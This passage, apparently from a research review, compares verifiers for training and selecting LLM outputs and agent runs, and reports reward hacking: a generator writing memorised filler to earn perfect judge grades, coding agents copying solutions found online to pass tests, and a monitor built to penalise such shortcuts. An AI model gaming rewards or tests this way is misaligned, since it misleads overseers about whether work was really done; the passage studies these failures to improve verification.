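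Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. The solutions then became much longer because long ones earned better grades. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average grade rose to a perfect 1.0. By then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question. The judge had access to the reference solution throughout, which should have made it harder to exploit than a verifier without one.

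Rewarding only the final answer avoided this collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then declined to 43.0%. The team used the same group-based training as DeepSeek-R1. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, none has an advantage over the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The share of answers with no advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

PAPO calculates two advantages for each answer and adds them. The first compares final answers across the whole group, and the second compares the judge's grades among the correct answers only. If two of four answers are correct, with grades of 1 and 0.5, the second advantage compares just those two grades.

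| Final answer | Grade | Advantage from final answer | Advantage from grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Not used | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Not used | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A wrong answer gains nothing from a high grade by the judge. If all four answers are right, the first advantage disappears, but the second still favours the better-reasoned ones. Multiplying the grade by the final-answer reward also prevents wrong answers from benefiting, but this peaked at 46.7%, almost the same as final-answer rewards alone.

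The next table gives OlympiadBench accuracy in percent after training with each kind of reward.

| Generator | Final-answer rewards | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2 | 73.4 |

PAPO was ahead in 28 of 30 comparisons across these models and six benchmarks, including tests of science and code. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the table compares the highest test score each method reached during training, which inflates both scores. PAPO also used a 20-billion-parameter judge with access to reference solutions, whereas the final-answer reward used only a simple program. Some of the gain may depend on the judge having those solutions.

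PAPO may also leave room for a slower form of exploitation, since a generator that already gets the right answer could still earn better grades by writing in ways the judge scores highly. The benchmark scores wouldn't reveal this, because they measure final answers. Stroebl and colleagues similarly note that if they had used the original unit tests both to select solutions and to evaluate them, they would not have seen the errors those tests missed. A developer who trains against a verifier therefore needs a different check to find out whether the answers have improved. OpenAI keeps its training verifier separate from the reviewer it gives to programmers, which makes such a check easier, provided the two don't miss the same errors.

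PRIME and PAPO both rely on knowing which final answers are right, so they are useful for maths problems with reference answers and code with good tests. An open-ended proof or a piece of advice may have no reference answer. Without one, the generator may learn to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly rewards.

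## Do the results carry over to agents that use tools over many steps?

A language model agent works in a loop. It runs a command or edits a file, sees the result, and decides what to do next. One attempt at a task, called a run, can take hundreds of actions, and much of this work has no reference answer. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent must rewrite a slow database query so that it runs faster and returns the same results. Many different queries would work, so a system can't find a good one by counting matching answers.

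Majority voting is therefore a much weaker alternative to a verifier than it is in maths. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to reports, spreadsheets and code by choosing the run most consistent with the others. (This group, from Google and Cambridge, is separate from both Zhang teams above.) Averaged over five benchmarks, voting scored only 0.3 points higher than a single run for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.8 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8.

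Process reward models are also harder to use with agents. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes rollout labelling as impractical for long agent runs. With eight rollouts per step, a five-step maths solution needs 40 short continuations. A run of 100 actions needs 800, averaging about 50 actions each, so labelling the run takes about 40,000 actions. Trained critics that score unfinished runs avoid this extra work, but they can do worse when a developer changes the model or the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools).

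However, besides reading an agent's work, a verifier can run the code, open the source document or recompute a total.

### Scoring runs from their transcripts

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* relies on reading. It shows a model the transcripts of two runs and asks for a score for each. An ordinary judge reports only its most likely score, but this method uses the probability the model gives to every level of the scale:

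score = sum over levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

Suppose a model gives one run a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another run 80% and 20%. An ordinary judge scores both runs 5, while weighting each score by its probability gives 4.6 and 4.8. The method then averages these scores over repeated checks and over separate criteria, such as whether the run met every requirement and whether its logs show errors.

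In one attempt at the database task, the agent waited five minutes for the slow query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In another, it stopped waiting and tested against a modified copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the flawed test, but in 100 comparisons on a five-point scale, it scored the two runs equally 88 times and the correct run higher 12 times. With the formula and 20 levels, it scored the correct run higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have picked the correct run about 56 times in total, so the gain over that baseline is about 21 comparisons.

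Ties also complicate a test with GPT-5.5, whose probabilities aren't available. The researchers passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used that model's probabilities. On pairs of one successful and one failed run, accuracy rose from 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own scores to 80.1%. But GPT-5.5's scores tied on 10.9% of pairs, and the measure seems to count every tie as a mistake. If so, breaking those ties at random would have raised GPT-5.5's own accuracy to just over 80%.

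With Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, accuracy on such pairs rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the scale became finer. Using 16 checks instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%, though extra checks helped less and less. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the method chose among several runs.

| Benchmark | Runs to choose from | Average single run | Selected run |
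|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software projects) | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| MedAgentBench (simulated patient records) | Five by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 |

A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1% on Terminal-Bench and 84.4% on SWE-Bench, so the method closed 38% and 25% of the gap. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to three of 89 tasks. On SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 has a published score of 76.8%, so simply using the best of the three generators would have captured a third of the gain. A weaker agent left more room for improvement. When the verifier compared every pair among 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, success rose from 52.6% to 67.4%. (The paper's headline 87.4% on RoboRewardBench is the share of pairs of robot videos ranked correctly, not a best-of-N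 result.)

The method can also choose an agent's next action, as a PRM does, but it needs no step labels. With nine proposals per step instead of one, success rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another test of tool-using agents, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. The scores are less useful for detecting that a run is going wrong, because they rise almost as steadily in failed runs as in successful ones. The average rank correlation between score and step number was 0.77 in failed runs and 0.85 in successful ones.

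### Checking what the agent delivered

A transcript may not contain the evidence needed to tell whether an agent's work is right. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that scores based on transcripts barely separate the candidate runs. They used LLM-as-a-Verifier with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna to score five runs, some successful and some not, for each of 36 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between a task's top two scores was 0.049.

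The gap between the top two runs doesn't measure the gap between good and bad runs, since both could be successful. The clustering also seems to come partly from how the method converts the difference between two runs' scores into a preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.2 becomes a preference of 0.55, and even a perfect run gets only 0.73 against a worthless one. A better test is whether the method ranks a successful run first, which it did for 24 of the 36 tasks.

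Sun's team built a verifier that inspects the files the agent left behind. One model plays six roles in separate conversations. The first role lists the claims that the result depends on. The second turns the task into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's work, so that the agent can't redefine the task as whatever it managed to do. The third looks for requirements that are missing or too strict. For each requirement, the remaining roles propose a test, run it, and review whether it was adequate. An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted", and a test that fails to run never counts as a pass.

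With gpt-5.6-luna in every role, this verifier ranked a successful run first for 30 of the 36 tasks, six more than LLM-as-a-Verifier with the same model. Three things weaken the comparison. Runs can easily tie when there are only a few verdicts, and the team credited a task if any run tied for first place was successful, whereas a real system would have to pick one. LLM-as-a-Verifier also had to run without token probabilities. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which provides them, its published result on the same runs corresponds to about 28 tasks. The new verifier was also much slower, taking tens of minutes to certify one run, while each of LLM-as-a-Verifier's comparisons took seconds.

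In two of the six misses, the verifier approved a failed run after checking it against files that the agent itself had produced. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read a clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive test.

Running code can also expose errors that the benchmark misses. One task was to write fast code that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector, which must satisfy a given equation. The benchmark checked one solution on a few ordinary random matrices and passed it. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries as large as 5 × 10²³, for which rounding made the answer violate the equation. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking. That seems a strong term for a bug in such an extreme case, although the agent had seen a similar failure in its own tests and kept the code. Because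 the benchmark counts this solution as correct, rejecting it could lower the verifier's score.

### The same model with more to go on

In another experiment, Sun's team let the agent call the verifier while it worked. The same model did the work and played all the verifier's roles, so this was self-checking. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
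|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software security flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The agent completed 30 tasks only when it had the verifier and nine only when it didn't, which is too lopsided to be luck. Unlike the model in the self-correction loops of 2023, this verifier could reject a result only on conclusive evidence, such as a counterexample. But the work took about ten times as long with the verifier, and the team didn't test how much the agent would have improved by spending that time on more attempts instead.

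VeriHarness, built by Zhang and colleagues, also has a model check its own work, but starts with ten finished runs. The researchers examined individual claims in Claude Opus 4.8's answers to APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks. Claims that all ten runs agreed on were wrong 34% of the time. When the runs disagreed, at least one was right for 74% of claims, but the most common version was right for only 47%.

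VeriHarness therefore runs two investigations in separate conversations. One checks the claims on which the runs disagree, and the other checks the claims they share. Suppose a task asks for a company's revenue. Two runs take 100 million from a draft report, a third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as dollars. The first investigation finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second checks the source and finds that the figure is in euros. In a third conversation, VeriHarness weighs both sets of findings, picks a run and, if allowed, corrects it.

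The verifier also has a library of "skills", short written procedures for catching common mistakes. One is to check that a growth rate covers the years in its label. The table gives average scores over the five benchmarks, with the same model as both generator and verifier throughout.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Judge reads all ten runs | 47.3 | 50.6 |
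| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge with files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Giving the judge files and tools added 2.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude. These gains only brought the judge level with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which opens no files. Access to evidence seems to help little when a model can't identify what to check.

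The experiments with parts removed support this. All of these versions could correct the run they chose.

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Files and tools only | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Both investigations, no skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Disagreements only, with skills | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Shared claims only, with skills | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Both investigations in one conversation, with skills | 52.6 | 55.3 |
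| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Without the skills, the two investigations added less than a point to the model's score with files and tools alone. The skills added more than two points. People wrote the skills, partly from failures on development tasks, and the scores above cover whole benchmarks, so some of the tested tasks may have shaped the skills. In a later experiment that avoids this problem, Claude wrote its own skills from graded failures on one set of tasks, and the team tested them on another. These skills raised scores by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 points on SpreadsheetBench 2, compared with having no skills.

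Errors that all ten runs share remain hard to catch. On APEX-Agents, selection added 6.1 points when the runs gave different answers and only 0.6 when they all gave the same one. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the verifier had checked a correct intermediate result and overlooked a mistake in a later step.

Verifying the runs cost less than generating them, whereas written checks in maths usually cost more than the solutions. The team spent over $100,000 generating about 26,000 runs, or nearly $40 for each set of ten. Selection cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and corrections roughly tripled those costs.

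### Different information or different weights?

VeriHarness never changes the verifier's weights, so its gains must come from better information, a better procedure or more computation. The same is true of OpenAI's Codex reviewer, which improved when it could search the whole project and run code. Comparing the judge with and without files and tools isolates the effect of access to evidence fairly well, although the judge with tools also did more work. Removing the skills isolates the effect of knowing what to check.

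There is much less evidence about changing the verifier's weights. Sun and colleagues replaced gpt-5.6-luna with a stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra, and kept the procedure the same. On one task, Luna had approved a wrong result because it relied on the agent's calculation. It had also rejected a correct result because no output displayed a version number. Terra made neither mistake. But both models approved a database repair after checking it against the agent's own repaired data, and both rejected a correct program for using a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed. The team chose tasks on which Luna was known to have made mistakes, which biases the comparison in Terra's favour. The swap also doesn't test whether a verifier more independent of the generator would do better, only whether a more capable one would.

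Sun's selection test allows a rough comparison between self-checking and a verifier from another company. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 28 tasks when judging its own runs, and gpt-5.6-luna got 24 when judging the same runs by the same general method. Self-checking did better, but DeepSeek's model had the advantage of token probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* has no equivalent comparison for its main Terminal-Bench result. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among GPT-5.5's runs improved on single runs, but the paper didn't test GPT-5.5 choosing among them itself.

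To test whether a verifier from another model family helps, researchers could replace the verifier's model with an equally capable one from another family and keep the runs, tools, skills and budget the same. Zhang and colleagues did not test this because a stronger verifier would make it hard to separate the effect of VeriHarness from the effect of ability. But they have released their runs, so other researchers could have Gemini and Claude check each other's. The shared errors would be the most interesting cases. Lu and colleagues' evidence for cross-family verification comes from models that could only read an answer. The advantage might shrink when either model can look up the fact in question, but it might remain when the verifier has to think of what to look up.

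### Rewards that coding agents learned to exploit

Better evidence matters even more when the agent trains against the verifier. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how several rewards for coding agents failed.

Agents are most often rewarded for passing a set of tests. Qwen builds training tasks from changes that programmers made to real projects, and some of the tests that come with them don't match the instructions. A few even require the output to reproduce a spelling mistake, so a sensible solution fails. Qwen had an agent check whether each task had clear instructions and tests that matched them. Removing the bad tasks improved training results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

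For web pages, the team tried a judge that reads the code and looks at screenshots. Models trained against it wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. Training with a judge that clicks through the page in a browser avoided this problem and produced better pages. The first judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain some of that disagreement, but it still matters because choosing among candidate pages depends on individual comparisons.

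*The Verification Horizon* also argues against training a reward model to predict what users want, because those wishes vary and often go unstated, and a stronger generator would exploit whatever the reward model left out. The team trained on users' replies instead. Of these, 20.0% expressed dissatisfaction, 3.5% expressed approval and the rest were neutral.

The most serious failure involved agents that passed the tests by cheating. In 4.3% of the training runs the team examined, the agent found a copy of the solution, for example in the original project online. Those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so training would reward copying. A copied fix may look the same as an original one, so checking the final files isn't enough to detect this. The team added a monitor that reads the record of each run and penalises suspicious steps. Another agent regularly reviews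 new runs for shortcuts that the monitor doesn't yet detect.

The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-Bench, as percentages of runs.

| Training | Passed without a shortcut | Passed with a shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2 | 28.6 | 68.8 |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5 | 0.6 | 61.1 |

Anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the wrong model. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves, and that developers have to keep updating the verifier. These results fit that view, but the monitor may understate how often the second model takes shortcuts. It both shaped the training and classified passes as shortcuts, so the 0.6% excludes any shortcut it can't recognise.
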